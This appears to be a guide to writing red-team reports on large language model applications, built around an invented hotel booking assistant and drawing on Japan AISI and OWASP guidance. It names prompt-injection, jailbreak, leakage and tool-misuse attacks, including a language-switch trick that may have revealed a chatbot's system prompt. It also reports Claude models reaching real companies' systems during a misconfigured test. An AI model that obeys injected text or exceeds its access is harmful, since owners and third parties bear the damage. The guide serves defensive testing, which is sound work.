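# How to structure a red-team report on a large language model application

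## What a red-team report is for and who reads it

A red-team report on a large language model application describes an authorized attack on that application. It records what the attackers tried, what worked, how much harm could result in real use, and what the owner should do about it. Most people who rely on the report took no part in the tests, and some may have only days to decide whether to release the product.

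A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, trained on a very large body of writing, that produces text in reply to text. An LLM application is the product that a company builds around such a model. It includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer that the user normally does not see), filters on inputs and outputs, documents the model can read, and tools it can operate, with their permissions. Many companies use another firm's model over the internet instead of running one themselves. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) warns that a secure, well-tested model from outside does not make the whole system secure, so testers should attack the system as a whole.

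Red teaming means testing a system, with the owner's permission, by attacking it as a hostile or careless user would. Testers try to find weak points before real attackers do, so that they can be strengthened. Because testers have a limited budget and a deadline, a real attacker may still succeed even if every attack in the exercise fails.

### The attacks, and an example

Reports on LLM applications mostly deal with four kinds of attack.

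- Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the application, and indirect when it arrives in a document, web page or email that the model reads.
- A jailbreak gets the model to produce content that its developer meant it to refuse, for instance by asking it to play a character who has no rules.
- Data leakage happens when the application shows people information they have no right to see, such as another customer's records or the system prompt.
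- Misuse of tools happens when an attacker gets the application to do something harmful with its powers, such as deleting a file or paying out money.

The categories overlap because prompt injection is often the method an attacker uses to cause the leaked record or the payment. The Japanese institute also classifies role-play and similar jailbreak techniques as direct prompt injection, so two careful teams can count the same attack under different names unless each defines its terms.

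OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks. Its 2026 list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first, disclosure of sensitive information second and "excessive agency" third. Excessive agency means damage that an application can do because its developer gave it too many functions or permissions, or too much freedom to act alone. Practitioners' votes determined three quarters of the ranking and data from 6,639 recorded incidents determined the rest, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). Prompt injection would not have made the list on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies fight injection hard, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is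 plausible, though difficult to check. Either way, a company cannot work out its own exposure from public incident counts, which is a good part of the reason to commission a test.

An invented hotel chain has a booking assistant that reads guests' emails, looks up bookings and can refund up to €200 without approval. Anyone can email it, so the inbox is an entry point for indirect prompt injection. An attacker could use a hostile email to steal booking records or obtain refunds. The same email would do very little if the assistant could only answer questions about breakfast hours.

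### Why a penetration-test report does not carry over unchanged

Security teams already have a format for this kind of document, the penetration test report. A penetration test is a permitted attack on a conventional computer system. OWASP's *Reporting*, a chapter of its web security testing guide, describes a typical report: scope, limitations and timeline, an executive summary, a table of findings with risk levels, the details of each finding, and appendices. Each finding has a reference number, a likelihood, an impact, an explanation of how to exploit the weakness, and steps to fix it.

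Nearly all of that is still useful for an LLM application, but the writer can no longer assume that a weakness is either present or absent and that an engineer who follows the steps will see it.

An LLM can give different outputs to the same input. The Japanese institute attributes this to the model's probabilistic behaviour and changing surroundings. It notes that an attack that failed in the test may succeed in operation, and one that succeeded may not work again. It therefore tells testers to set clear criteria for success and a number of repetitions. An engineer reading the report needs to know how often the steps to reproduce an attack worked, as well as the steps themselves.

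Whether an attack succeeded may be a matter of judgement. Suppose a tester asks the booking assistant about another guest, and the assistant declines to give the room number but confirms that the guest arrives on Friday. Whether that counts as a leak depends on the rule the team adopted. A refund is easier to judge because it shows up in the payment records. Automated attack tools also mark many failed attacks as successful, so the institute wants experts to check the flagged attacks by hand. OWASP's criteria for companies that buy red-team services similarly treat human verification of high-severity findings as a core expectation, according to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* (2026).

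The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, advises that a test team can verify a fix only by running a "mirror copy" of the original test. This is sound advice for a missing software patch, but an attack on an LLM that works one time in ten will fail nine single retests out of ten, even if nobody has fixed anything.

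A real fix may also lower an attack's success rate without removing the weakness. The Japanese institute recommends defences such as filters on inputs and outputs, but adds that they aren't guaranteed to prevent threats reliably. The leaders of OWASP's project go further and tell developers to build the surrounding system so that "when the model is fooled, and it will be, nothing important breaks". For the hotel chain, that suggests lowering the refund limit or having a member of staff approve each refund, rather than relying on a better-worded system prompt. "Fixed" is therefore often too strong a word for the report. The writer needs to be able to record that the owner has reduced a weakness, along with the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after the fixes, and the named person who accepts it.

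In tests of an LLM application, attacks ordinarily work only some of the time and ratings depend on human judgement. A report that leaves this out will mislead readers about most of its findings. Both also occur in conventional security testing, where some exploits work only now and then and ratings have always involved judgement.

### The readers and the decisions they take

A penetration-test report traditionally serves executives and technical staff. A red-team report on an LLM application has more kinds of readers, partly because the application can cause harm that is not a security failure in the usual sense, such as giving a guest false information about a refund.

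The executive decides whether to release the product, delay it or pay for more work. The product owner, who is responsible for what the application does, decides which features go live and with what limits. Engineers decide what to change. A risk or compliance officer judges whether the remaining risks are acceptable under the company's rules and the law. An auditor, or a business customer considering buying the application, decides how far to trust the test.

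| Reader | Decision | Section they need | Question it must answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | Release, delay or fund | Executive risk summary | What is the worst realistic outcome, and what would it take to prevent it? |
| Product owner | Which features go live, and with what limits | Table of findings; recommendations | Which feature creates the risk, and what do users lose if we restrict it? |
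| Engineer | What to change, and in what order | Detailed findings; logs | How do I make the attack happen again, and how will I know that it has stopped? |
| Risk or compliance officer | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable | Ratings; heat-map; residual risk | How did the team arrive at the ratings, and who accepts what is left? |
| Auditor or customer | Whether to rely on the test | Scope; methodology | What did the team leave out, and how did it decide that an attack had worked? |

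These readers' needs conflict. An engineer wants the exact text of the attack, which a customer should probably not have and an executive has no use for. In 2008, NIST advised that a report with several audiences may need several formats. Some commercial tools now provide them. Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming using Attack Library Report* describes one test that the user can export either as a spreadsheet of every attack iteration, for practitioners, or as a PDF summary, for executives.

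Even with two formats, the report still has to translate technical failures into business impact, which is harder. The hotel chain's chief executive would learn almost nothing from "Indirect prompt injection through the email channel", but could act on "A stranger could email us and receive a refund of up to €200 that no member of staff has approved". OWASP's criteria for buyers list this kind of translation among the signs of a strong supplier, and claims of complete coverage among the warning signs.

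### The skeleton of the report

A full report has the following parts, in the order in which people read them.

1. Version record: dates, authors, changes, and who may have a copy.
2. Executive risk summary: the main dangers in plain language, and the decision that the executive has to take.
3. Scope: what the team tested, with what access, and what it left out.
4. Methodology: how the team chose and ran its attacks, and how it judged and counted successes.
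5. Findings: a table of all the weaknesses, then an entry for each one with its evidence.
6. Ratings: the severity and likelihood of each finding, usually with a heat-map, which is a coloured grid that places the findings by those two measures.
7. Recommendations: the fixes, the people responsible, the dates, the retests and the residual risk.
8. Appendices: logs, definitions of the rating levels, and the full list of attacks, failed ones included.

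OWASP's penetration-test layout puts scope, limitations and timeline before the executive summary, while Zeltser's *Security Assessment Report Template* opens with the summary. For a busy executive who may stop after one page, the summary should come first. This reader may never reach the limitations, so the most important of them has to go in the summary too. If the team could not test the refund tool, for example, it should disclose that on the first page.

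The team writes the report in a different order. *Tips for Creating a Strong Cybersecurity Assessment Report*, from the security training organisation SANS, recommends starting with the analysis of the data and the priorities, then writing up the method and scope, then the findings with their supporting data, and finally the executive summary. Each part depends on earlier work. For example, a line in the summary about unauthorised refunds depends on a rating, which depends on a finding, which depends on the team's rule for what counts as a success. If someone corrects the finding, the rating and the summary may have to change too.

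A team that writes its summary in the first week will also be tempted to fit later results to it. But the team should write down the scope and the rule for success before the first attack, when nobody yet knows which version of the rule would make the product look best.

### Two documents: the results report and the final report

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides the work on the report in two. Its guide sets out fifteen steps for a red-team exercise, and STEPs 11 to 13 cover the writing.

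In STEP 11 the attackers analyse what they found. Where necessary, they meet the managers who develop and provide the system, and the information systems and security departments, to confirm the conditions under which each weakness appears and discuss the likely damage. If a weakness is serious and urgent, they tell the people concerned immediately, without waiting for a report.

In STEP 12 the attackers write the results report, a factual account of what they did and found. It gives the date and time of the tests, the preconditions, the routes of intrusion, the list of scenarios and the items to check. For a successful attack it adds the attacker's intent, the actual inputs and responses, why the attack counted as a success and the risk to the system. The attackers also record whether the system's operators noticed, and they suggest possible remedies. The system's managers and other stakeholders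 then review the draft for factual errors, as necessary.

In STEP 13, the managers responsible for the system take over and use the results report to write the final report. They work out what the risk to the system means for the business, evaluate how likely a successful attack is and how much damage it would do, and assess whether the people who run the system could respond effectively. They also set out the direction for improvement and possible measures, taking the launch date into account, and present the report to senior management if necessary.

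For the hotel chain, the results report would document, with logs, that a hostile email led the assistant to issue a refund, and would note that nobody in operations noticed. The final report would estimate what a week of such refunds might cost, discuss whether the finance department would spot them, and propose a measure such as launching with the refund tool switched off. The attackers supply the skeleton's scope, methodology, evidence and logs, while the owner supplies the summary, ratings, planned measures and residual risk.

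The separation mainly protects the evidence, because the person who wants the product out by June does not write the account of what went wrong with it. It also suits what each side knows, since the attackers understand how the injection worked but don't know how many refunds the chain pays on an ordinary day. The owner can also circulate the final report without the working attack text.

Two documents take longer to write than one, though, and they can become inconsistent when somebody corrects one and forgets the other. More seriously, the manager who has to answer for a weakness writes the version that executives read, and can change "severe" to "manageable" without saying anything false.

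The review for factual errors is also a weak point, more so for an LLM application than for a conventional one. When an attack's success is partly a matter of judgement, a product manager can dispute the judgement and call it a correction of fact. Running the attack again may not settle the argument, since the result may differ. An easy safeguard is to attach the results report to the final report, log every change from the review with its reason, and let the lead attacker record any disagreement.

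A small company whose engineers test their own product may find two documents excessive. OWASP says that even its ordinary report layout may be overkill for internal work. The company would keep most of the benefit by writing one document with two labeled parts, a factual part that the owner may not edit and an assessment that the owner signs.

### What the main guidance asks for

The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide gives the fullest account of who writes what. Its annex draws on an actual red-team exercise against an LLM system that retrieves documents, and the institute has published sample outputs in Japanese to accompany it.

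The newest general guidance is OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which divides an exercise into eight phases, the last two being reporting and remediation. OWASP opened a draft to public comment in the summer of 2026 and now lists the finished manual on its site, dated October 20, 2026. The draft was also numbered 1.0, so anyone who cites the manual should include the date. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual and has an interest in promoting it, described the draft's contents in July.

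| Part of the report | Japan AI Safety Institute | OWASP's manual, as NeuralTrust described the draft | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account of the test | Dates, preconditions, intrusion routes, scenarios | Reproducible scoring that holds up when the model changes | Test methodology, results and analysis |
| Success of an attack | The reason for counting it as a success | Attack success rate and other measures | Validation of findings to remove false positives |
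| Consequences | Risk to the system, then business impact in a separate document | Data exposed, reach of the damage, severity on a consistent scale | Vulnerabilities in systems, networks and the organisation, with root causes |
| What happens next | Direction of improvement and candidate measures | A means of detection for each confirmed exploit; successful attacks reused as regression tests | A plan of action with tasks, resources and milestones |

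The differences reflect what each body was writing about. NIST was writing about networks and servers, where a finding might be an unpatched machine. Its guidance is strongest on follow-through, calling for a root cause and a recommendation for every finding, and a plan that somebody keeps up to date. It doesn't provide a way to record an attack that works only some of the time.

OWASP's manual fills that gap with counts. Its practice is to turn each successful attack into a regression test, which engineers rerun whenever they change the application. This also suits a product whose underlying model may change every few months.

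STEP 12 of the Japanese guide requires the reason for calling an attack successful but does not mention the number of attempts, even though the guide elsewhere includes an instruction to set one. A team that used STEP 12 as its checklist could produce a results report in which an attack that worked once in fifty tries looks the same as one that worked every time. The sensible course is to use the Japanese division of labour and list of contents, add the number of attempts and successes for each attack, and borrow NIST's plan of action for the final report.

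## Scope: what was tested, with what access, and what was left out

The results of a red-team exercise hold for one version of an application, set up in one way and attacked over a few days or weeks. The scope section identifies that version and set-up so that readers can work out whether the results apply to the product they have. It also lists what the team did not attack. Auditors and customers depend on that list to tell untested parts from parts that withstood every attack, since neither appears in a table of findings.

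### The fields, and the mistakes they prevent

The Japan AI Safety Institute lists facts that testers should collect before they plan an attack, including the model, the system prompt, the filters, and the plug-ins with their privileges. Most of these facts belong in the report too.

| Field | What the team records | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, exact version and settings | Applying the results to a newer model with the same product name |
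| Dates | First and last day of testing | Treating an old test as current |
| System prompt | Version number, and where the owner keeps a copy | Relying on instructions that someone has since rewritten |
| Filters | Each input and output filter, and whether it was on or off | Mistaking a test of the unprotected model for a test of the product |
| Tools and permissions | What each tool can do, and up to what limit | Overlooking a power that nobody attacked |
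| Documents and data | What the application could read, and whether the records were real | Assuming the team tried to extract records that were not there |
| Languages | Languages of the attacks | Assuming that a refusal in English will hold in Spanish |
| Environment | Live system, staging copy or development version, with known differences | Expecting the live system to behave exactly like the copy |
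| Access | What the attackers knew, and which entry points they used | Misjudging how hard the attack would be for an outsider |
| Monitoring | Any alarms that staff turned off for the test | Blaming staff for missing an attack they could not have seen |
| Time and staff | Working days, number of testers and their expertise | Taking a two-day check for a thorough search |
| Rules of engagement | Forbidden attacks, and the conditions for stopping | Assuming the application resists an attack that the rules forbade |

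Testers call a test black-box if the attackers know nothing about the inside of the system, white-box if they have its design, often including the system prompt, and gray-box if their access falls in between. A black-box test comes closest to an outsider's position, but attackers who can read the system prompt can tailor their attacks to it. Few applications fit a single label. A company that rents a commercial model usually can't see inside it, so even a team with the application's full design has to treat the model as a black box. The team should therefore state its level of access to each component.

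Tests on the live system are the most realistic, but they can slow the service for real users and set off its defences. Testing a staging copy, which imitates the live system, is safer, but the institute warns that the results may differ.

The institute also advises testers to ask in advance for some monitoring to be relaxed, because an exercise can flood the logs with alerts. This is practical, but a report that nobody noticed the exercise then means very little, because the security department has silenced the alerts at the testers' request.

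Language is easy to overlook when setting the scope of a test. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) observe in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most testing is still limited to English. A team working only in English would probably not have tried one of the attacks in the sample final report in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド 別添* (2025). The testers told a company's internal chatbot that its existing instructions were for English-speaking users and gave it new ones for Japanese speakers. The chatbot may have revealed part of its system prompt in response.

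A team can copy every field from the test plan and still describe the system wrongly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that Anthropic attributed the access to a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation firm. The team should therefore record how it checked each entry on the environment, filters and permissions, for instance by trying to open an outside website from the test system.

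### Why the unit tested is the application

Suppose the hotel chain uses the same model in a booking assistant and a staff search tool. In the booking assistant, a stranger's email could cost the chain €200 each time an injection succeeds. The staff tool only answers employees' questions from internal documents. A stranger can't reach it, but a curious employee might use it to find a salary list that somebody saved in the wrong folder. Testing the model alone would produce the same results for both products and would not cover refunds or salaries.

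The two products also need different definitions of failure. The chatbot in the Japanese sample serves employees who do security work, so the Japan AI Safety Institute expects it to explain hacking methods when their job requires it. If the booking assistant gave the same explanation, the report should list it as a finding.

Majumdar and colleagues criticise current practice for focusing on model flaws and neglecting the systems and people around the models. They propose red teaming both the model and the whole system, with system-level work covering seven stages from a product's inception to its retirement. At inception, the red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. This is a reasonable demand on a company, but a team brought in to attack a finished booking assistant can't meet it. The team can be honest about this by stating in the scope that it attacked the application as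 built and did not review the decision to let it pay refunds.

Tests of the model alone are still useful because they are easy to run in bulk. In the Japanese sample, the testers ran about 10,000 prepared attack inputs against the model and also attacked the whole system. A report that covers both kinds of test should keep their results separate, because a filter may stop an input that defeats the model, and a model that refuses a typed request may follow the same request in a retrieved document.

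### How scope follows from assets and risk scenarios

No team can attack everything, so it needs a way to choose what to test. In the Japanese guide, the team starts with a diagram of how information moves between the model and the other components of the system. The team then identifies the assets, meaning the information or functions that most need protection, and decides how well the application must do on each of several safety viewpoints. It uses these to develop risk scenarios, short accounts of what could go wrong and whom it would harm.

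For the booking assistant, the main assets are the guests' records and the chain's money. One risk scenario is that a stranger's email causes a refund on somebody else's booking. The scope therefore includes the inbox, the refund tool, its €200 limit and the finance department's checks on payments. The breakfast hours page can be left out unless the assistant reads it and an attacker could edit it.

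The chatbot in the sample uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG): the application searches a store of documents and passes the relevant passages to the model with the user's question. The diagram shows this in six steps, from question to answer. It also lists two assets, the company's know-how and personal information, both held in the document store. The institute then sets a required level for each of ten viewpoints.

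| Viewpoint | Required level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Control of harmful output | High | Staff need some hacking information for their work, but the chatbot must still withhold harmful material that the work does not require |
| Prevention of false information | High | An error used in security work could lead to an incident at a customer |
| Fairness and inclusion | Low | Staff use the chatbot to gather information, and customers don't receive its answers directly |
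| High-risk or unintended use | Low | Only employees use it, so misuse would have little effect |
| Privacy | Medium | Company rules ban the most sensitive personal data from the store but allow other personal data needed for work |
| Security | High | The store holds confidential information, and staff rely on the answers |
| Explainability | Medium | Staff need to check which passage an answer came from |
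| Robustness | Medium | Answers should stay stable when the input is unexpected, but they do not go straight to customers |
| Data quality | High | Some data must never enter the store |
| Verifiability | High | The company must be able to investigate an incident |

The reasons are the most useful part of the table, because a reader can check them against the current product. Four of them depend on customers not receiving the chatbot's answers directly. If the company opened the chatbot to customers, those four levels would need to be reassessed.

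"Security: High" is a required level, and the chatbot may fall well short of it. The column heading should make this clear, because a hurried reader could take the entry for a good mark. A second column could show what the team tested, because the Japan AI Safety Institute treats explainability, data quality and verifiability as outside red teaming. The sample requires a high level for two of those three, but the exercise examined neither.

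The requirement about false information has a similar gap, because the team attacked the chatbot with a contaminated document but did not check whether the chatbot's ordinary answers were true. The institute discloses this on the last page of the sample, among the general observations, but this disclosure belongs in the scope, next to the word "High".

### What the team left out

The sample lists seven risk scenarios. In R-5, the chatbot reveals the contents of documents that the employee asking the question has no right to see. The team wrote three attack scenarios for R-5 but ran none of them, which cut the number of prepared attack procedures from 70 to 61.

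Without this disclosure, a reader who saw R-5 in the list of scenarios and no access-control weakness among the results would conclude that the chatbot respects each employee's permissions. Another table in the sample, which links the weaknesses to all seven scenarios, would strengthen that impression.

The final report marks R-5 as not run but gives no reason. The reason appears in a worksheet that the Japan AI Safety Institute reproduces in its annex. The team first rated the attack's feasibility as medium to high, then lowered it to low because nobody managed access rights in that environment, so an attacker had no permissions to get round. A reader who sees only "not run" can't tell whether the permissions worked or didn't exist.

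The decision to leave out R-5 was also closer than it looks. The worksheet's cut-off for running a scenario was an overall risk of medium or above. R-5 had high impact and, after the change, low feasibility, which is medium on the institute's example grid. The team recorded its risk as "medium to low" and did not run it. That may well have been a sensible judgement, but the final report should have included it.

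The reason for leaving out R-5 will also soon stop applying. To address another weakness, the sample proposes access controls based on how confidential each document is. Once the company installs them, the chatbot will have permissions to bypass, and R-5 will be a realistic risk that nobody has tested.

Teams leave things out for many reasons, and the reader's next step depends on the reason. If the team rated a scenario as unlikely, the reader can check the assumption behind the rating. If the provider's terms forbid an attack, the owner can ask the provider for its own test results. If time ran out, the owner can pay for more testing. For example, the Japan AI Safety Institute says testers may have to exclude a commercial model's training data because the vendor does not make it public.

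Some attacks are too harmful or legally doubtful to run even as a test. The guide tells teams to document high-risk scenarios in the report even if they decide not to run them. For the hotel chain, one such scenario is a hijacked assistant that writes to guests and asks for their card numbers. The testers can't try this on real guests, who never agreed to take part. But if the report omits it, the executive will decide on the release without knowing about what may be the worst outcome.

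### What the team set up in advance

The testers may also create conditions that help an attack. In the Japanese sample, they assumed that an employee had mistakenly put a confidential document into the store and that an attacker had added a contaminated one. Both documents were in place before the attacks began.

A team with a few weeks can't wait for an employee to make a mistake, so it can legitimately assume that one has happened and test what follows. The results then depend on that assumption. Two of the successful attacks in the sample searched the store for confidential material. They show that if somebody uploads a confidential document by mistake, other users can find it through the chatbot, but they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

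A reader who did not know the documents were planted could conclude that the company had already exposed a real confidential document. The contaminated document could also lead the reader to think that the attackers had broken into the store, a step the exercise only assumed. Either mistake would make the danger look more immediate than the evidence warrants, and could send the company looking for an intruder who does not exist.

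In a note beside the diagram, the Japan AI Safety Institute explains that the conditions were chosen to make the attacks succeed and that a real results report need not include them. This is harmless if it means only that a real exercise would not normally plant documents. But it is wrong as advice to a team that has planted them, and it conflicts with the institute's own guide, which lists preconditions as part of the results report. The scope should list every planted item, who planted it and which findings depend on it.

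### When the results go out of date

The scope describes an application that its owner will keep changing. The Japan AI Safety Institute says new red teaming may be needed after further training of the model, a change to the system prompt, new or altered security measures, or shifts in the outside world or in the data. It also singles out systems that learn from their users' inputs, since these change without a new release.

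The sample shows how a new feature can invalidate a finding of low risk. The institute considers harmful commands in the chatbot's output a small risk because the output doesn't go to any other system that could run them. It warns that later changes to the specification could make the risk real. If the company connected the chatbot to a tool that runs commands, the same attack would be far more serious, even with the model unchanged.

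Model changes are harder to notice because some providers update a model without renaming it, so the application can change even if the company does nothing. The application's owner should pin the exact model version if the provider allows it. If not, the scope section should warn readers that the test date is the only guide to which version the team attacked.

If the scope lists the changes that would put the results in doubt, the product owner can check planned changes against it. For most applications, the list would look something like this:

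| Change | What it puts in doubt | Least that the team should retest |
|---|---|---|
| The provider updates or replaces the model | Any result that depended on the model's refusal | The successful attacks, and a selection of those that failed |
| The owner adds a tool or raises a limit | The consequences of every injection | All scenarios in which an attacker could use the new power |
| Someone rewrites the system prompt or changes a filter | Results that depended on the old wording or settings | Attacks that the old version stopped, and attacks on the new text |
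| The application gains new documents or access rights | Results about leakage | Leakage attacks on the new material, including scenarios left out earlier |
| New kinds of user, or a new language | The assumed attackers and the required levels | The main scenarios, from the new users' position or in the new language |

The failed attacks in the first row are easy to overlook because engineers naturally rerun the attacks that worked, to check whether the update stopped them. But the new model may also be vulnerable to attacks that the old one refused.

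Not every change needs a full exercise. After release, the guide allows a team to concentrate on particular scenarios or threats, and correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt is unlikely to justify another two weeks of testing. The results should still have an end date, because attackers find new methods even when the product stays the same. Six months is a reasonable default for an application that can spend money, though the right period depends on how quickly the product and attacks change.

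### A sample scope statement for the booking assistant

The details below are invented.

> Two testers attacked version 2.3 of the booking assistant from 5 to 16 October 2026, working ten days each. The assistant used the provider's model version of 1 September 2026 and system prompt version 14, with input and output filters on throughout. The testers used a staging copy with 400 invented guests and a dummy payment service. As in the live product, the assistant could look up any booking and refund up to €200 without approval. On the first morning a tester confirmed these permissions and checked that the copy could not reach the live payment system. The testers could read the system prompt and the design documents, but could not see inside the model. They sent all their attacks as emails, mostly in English, and placed them directly in the assistant's inbox, bypassing the company's spam filter.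 The results therefore cover only what can happen once a hostile email arrives, not how many would get through. The rules forbade contact with real guests, attacks on the provider's servers and any attempt to overload the system. The testers had to stop at once if a real payment or a real guest's record appeared. Monitoring stayed on, and the security department knew the dates. These results expire on 16 April 2027, or earlier if the model, system prompt, filters, tools, refund limit, documents, users or languages change.

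The table that goes with the statement needs a reason in every row. "Partly tested" is the easiest status to abuse, since a single attempt could justify it, so those rows should also name the part the team covered.

| Area | Status | What the team covered, or why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds caused by a hostile email | Tested | All planned attacks, in English |
| Disclosure of another guest's booking | Tested | All planned attacks, in English |
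| Attacks in Spanish | Partly tested | Refund attacks only; one tester speaks Spanish |
| Instructions hidden in attachments | Partly tested | PDF files only; the assistant also reads images |
| Detection by staff | Partly tested | Office hours only; the assistant also works at night |
| Attacks in French and German | Not tested | Neither tester speaks these languages, though guests write in both |
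| The company's spam filter | Not tested | The testers bypassed it to save time |
| Overloading the assistant with requests | Not tested | The provider's terms forbid it |
| Requests for guests' card numbers, sent by a hijacked assistant | Not tested; high risk | A realistic test would deceive people who had not agreed to take part |
| An employee who plants instructions in a booking record | Not tested; high risk | Time ran out; the team recommends a test before release |

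## Methodology: how the attacks were chosen and run

The methodology section is for an engineer who has to repeat the attacks and an auditor who has to judge whether the team searched hard enough. The engineer needs the exact inputs and settings for each successful attack. The auditor also needs details of the failed attacks, because "we found no way to read another guest's booking" means little after three attempts but more after three hundred different ones.

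### From a risk scenario to an attempt

Under the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, a team works from a general worry to a specific test in stages.

| Stage | What the team writes down | Booking assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenario | What could go wrong, and whom it would harm | A stranger's email causes a refund on somebody else's booking |
| Attack scenario | The environment, the entry point and the combination of techniques | An email to the staging copy hides instructions inside an ordinary complaint |
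| Procedure | Exact inputs, settings and order of steps | The text of the email, the booking it names and the state of the refund tool beforehand |
| Attempt | One complete run, from a fresh start to a judged outcome | The tester resets the copy, sends the email and checks the payment records |

An auditor can follow this chain in either direction if every item has a reference number. In the Japanese sample, T-6B-1 is the first procedure for attack scenario S-6B, which belongs to risk scenario R-6. The numbering also makes it easy to spot a risk scenario with no procedures.

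The institute suggests planning attacks on each risk scenario at three points. The testers try to get hostile text to the model, either past the input checks or through a document the model reads. They try to make the model produce harmful output. Then they check whether that output gets past any later checks and does damage. With the booking assistant, a hostile email might reach the model and cause it to request a refund, but the payment service might reject the request. The log should show how far each attempt got, because an engineer would want to know how close a failed attack came to succeeding.

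Testers need good records to repeat an attack. For automated tools, the institute advises keeping every log the tool can produce. For manual work, it recommends a proxy, which sits between the tester and the application and records everything that passes through. Without one, a tester who tries forty variations in an afternoon is unlikely to remember exactly which wording worked.

### What the Japanese figures show

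The team in the sample developed its seven risk scenarios into 21 attack scenarios. It dropped R-5 and ran the remaining 61 prepared procedures, plus 12 that it modified during the exercise and 27 that it invented. Seven procedures succeeded or may have succeeded.

| Origin of the procedure | Run | Succeeded or possibly succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Written in advance | 61 | 4 |
| Modified during the exercise | 12 | 1 |
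| Invented during the exercise | 27 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 7 |

The improvised procedures succeeded about as often as the prepared ones, roughly one time in fourteen, and the numbers are too small to rank them. They were useful because they found problems the prepared ones missed. Risk scenario R-1 concerns hostile prompts that make the chatbot depart from its intended behaviour, and none of the procedures prepared for it was among the seven successes. But one improvised procedure overrode the chatbot's required output format and made it print a phrase of the tester's choosing. The other produced the only sign that the chatbot might reveal its system prompt.

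This supports the guide's advice to start with prepared attacks and adjust them to the application's responses. The report should therefore label each procedure as prepared, modified or new. If all of them are prepared, an auditor has reason to suspect that the team only ran a checklist.

The figures don't measure how much of the danger the team covered. There are 21 attack scenarios because the team wrote three for each of the seven risks, one for each point of attack. This template is sensible, but another would have produced a different total. "7 out of 100" also doesn't mean that the chatbot is 93% secure, because nobody knows how many other procedures a real attacker could invent. The Japan AI Safety Institute acknowledges this in the sample, declining to say whether the procedures were numerous, comprehensive or detailed enough, and giving no guarantee that other weaknesses don't exist.

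The sample final report still leaves out details an auditor would want. It describes the seven procedures that worked but not the 93 that failed. It doesn't give the number of attempts per procedure, or how many of the roughly 10,000 inputs in the separate test of the model got through. It lists five people who planned and ran the attacks, but not the hours they worked. A real report could easily include all of this in an appendix.

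### Scans, people and AI agents

An automated scan sends prepared prompts to the application. It covers known attacks quickly, and an engineer can rerun it with the same inputs. However, as the Japan AI Safety Institute points out, a scan handles anything outside its database poorly and doesn't adapt to the system being tested.

The results of more flexible automated searches depend heavily on their settings. In *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026), a simple search found no attacks in 180 seconds, while three simple searches of 60 seconds each found three attacks in total. A more elaborate 180-second search reported 26 findings, but only five were real attacks, all of the same type. These are small numbers from one experiment, but a report that automated testing found nothing could reflect the settings as much as the application.

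Human testers can read a response and change their next move, as a real attacker would. Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, cite research in which human panels far outdid automated methods at attacks spread over several messages. Developers have since built automated attackers that can hold such conversations, so the gap has probably narrowed. Purpura and colleagues also note that crowdsourced attackers tend to send variations on the same template, so hiring more people doesn't necessarily widen the range of attacks. A description of what the testers know how to do is therefore more informative than a count of them.

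An AI agent receives a goal, then writes and revises its own attacks. The system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) ran 674 attacks in 7,727 trials against Meta's Llama Scout model in about three hours, with a success rate of about 85%. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) puts the cost of generating each successful attack at no more than ten cents. At these prices, even a small company can reasonably be expected to test more than a handful of prompts.

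The speed also leaves people with more findings to review. The Llama Scout exercise produced 232 findings that the system automatically classified as critical. The target was a model, not a finished product, so the label can't reflect what an application would do with the output. A report based on such a run should give the number of findings a person checked.

The choice of attacker model also affects the results. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) compared models over 400 penetration-test runs. Gemini Flash-Lite fully exploited the target in 85% of its runs and GPT-4o-mini in 56%. But GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs, which makes it more useful for finding new routes. Claude's measured completion rate was too low because the test software didn't retry when Anthropic's service was overloaded. If a report doesn't record failed runs, readers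 could mistake the effects of an overloaded server for evidence that the application is secure.

Agents have also done well compared with professionals. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an agent system called ARTEMIS outperformed nine of ten human testers on a university network of about 8,000 machines. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. Agents produced more false positives than the human testers and had trouble with graphical interfaces. The test is a year old and the target was a conventional network, so the results are only a rough guide to today's agents and to LLM applications.

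Most teams should scan for known attacks, use an agent to widen the search, and have people check the results and investigate anything odd. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) still describes manual work as critical for finding new kinds of attack. The report needs different details for each method.

| Method | What the report records | What readers can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
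| Automated scan | Tool and version, prompt set and its date, settings, running time, results checked by a person | Whether the scan included recent attacks, and how many alarms were false |
| Manual attack | Hours, testers' skills and languages, changes to the written procedures | Whether the team had the time and knowledge to go beyond the script |
| AI agent | Attacker model and version, instructions, access, spending limit, number of runs, refusals and crashes | Whether a failed attack reflects a strong application or a weak attacker |

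OpenAI gives a similar warning about the AI agents it uses to audit its own models. The agents' results depend on their methods, access and resources, and don't show how often a problem occurs in real use, according to РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ*.

### The instructions given to the attackers

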